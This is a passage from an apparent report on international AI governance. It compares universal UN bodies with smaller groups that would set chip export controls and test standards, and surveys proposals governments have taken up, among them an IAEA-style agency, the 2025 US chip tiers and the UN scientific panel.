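Governments could also keep the existing mix of AI bodies and give them clearer roles. Universal bodies such as the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue would assess the evidence and hear from every state. Smaller groups would set test standards, control chip exports or inspect data centres. The nuclear regime already works roughly like this, with a nearly universal treaty, a 35-member board that judges compliance, and a 48-member group of suppliers.

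The small groups would decide how much weight to give other governments' views. If ten governments wrote the rules for chip exports after hearing from 180 others, those 180 would have no control over the result. The ten could reduce this problem, though without giving outsiders a vote, by publishing draft rules for comment, admitting observers, and letting any state join if it met published conditions. They could also agree to reconsider their limits after each report of the UN panel.

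Overlapping bodies can also contradict each other. Cihon and colleagues recommend tracking whether the bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether any of them deals with new problems that the others miss. The OECD or a UN coordinating board could publish the results. Cihon and colleagues leave open whether the bodies will organise themselves. The scattered trade agreements of the last century took decades to come together in the World Trade Organization.

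Chinese institutions have promoted a UN-centred system of AI governance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which experts from Chinese companies and universities wrote with foreign colleagues, calls for one and criticises export controls for reducing the room for cooperation. An American-led group could still set binding rules on chips within a regime complex, but China would probably stay out, and the rules would then be weakest between the two countries whose rivalry matters most.

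### What governments have taken up

As of April 2026, international proposals to control AI through computing power were still ideas or in early talks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Governments have made the most progress on the parts of these proposals that require the least of them.

In 2023, prominent figures including António Guterres supported an AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The UN's advisory body on AI considered the idea the next year and decided not to recommend it for the time being. Belfield hoped that an agency could grow out of the network of testing institutes and the AI summits. The institutes have run joint tests, but the summits have moved away from safety. In Seoul in 2024, governments planned to propose, in time for the Paris summit, levels of risk that would be too severe to accept, but the Paris statement didn't include any.

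France's summit organiser, Anne Bouverot, had called for a World AI Organization that would set binding standards. The summit didn't create one. Five months later, China proposed an organisation with a similar name, but it hasn't said what duties members would have.

The United States came closest to a chip agreement in January 2025, when the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy advanced chips fairly freely, most other countries faced limits they could ease by meeting security conditions, and rivals such as China remained cut off. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before most of it took effect. No group of countries certifies other countries' AI laws, although President Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call's principles resembles the certification proposal. The talks between the United States and China cover warnings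 and military use, and neither government has proposed a joint limit on training.

The proposal for a scientific panel has changed the most. Canada and France suggested an international panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Cihon and colleagues recount that the United States blocked it in the G7 in 2019, after which the talks moved to the OECD. The talks produced the Global Partnership on AI, a smaller group of mostly rich countries, in 2020. The UN created its own panel in 2025, and the United States voted against appointing its first members.
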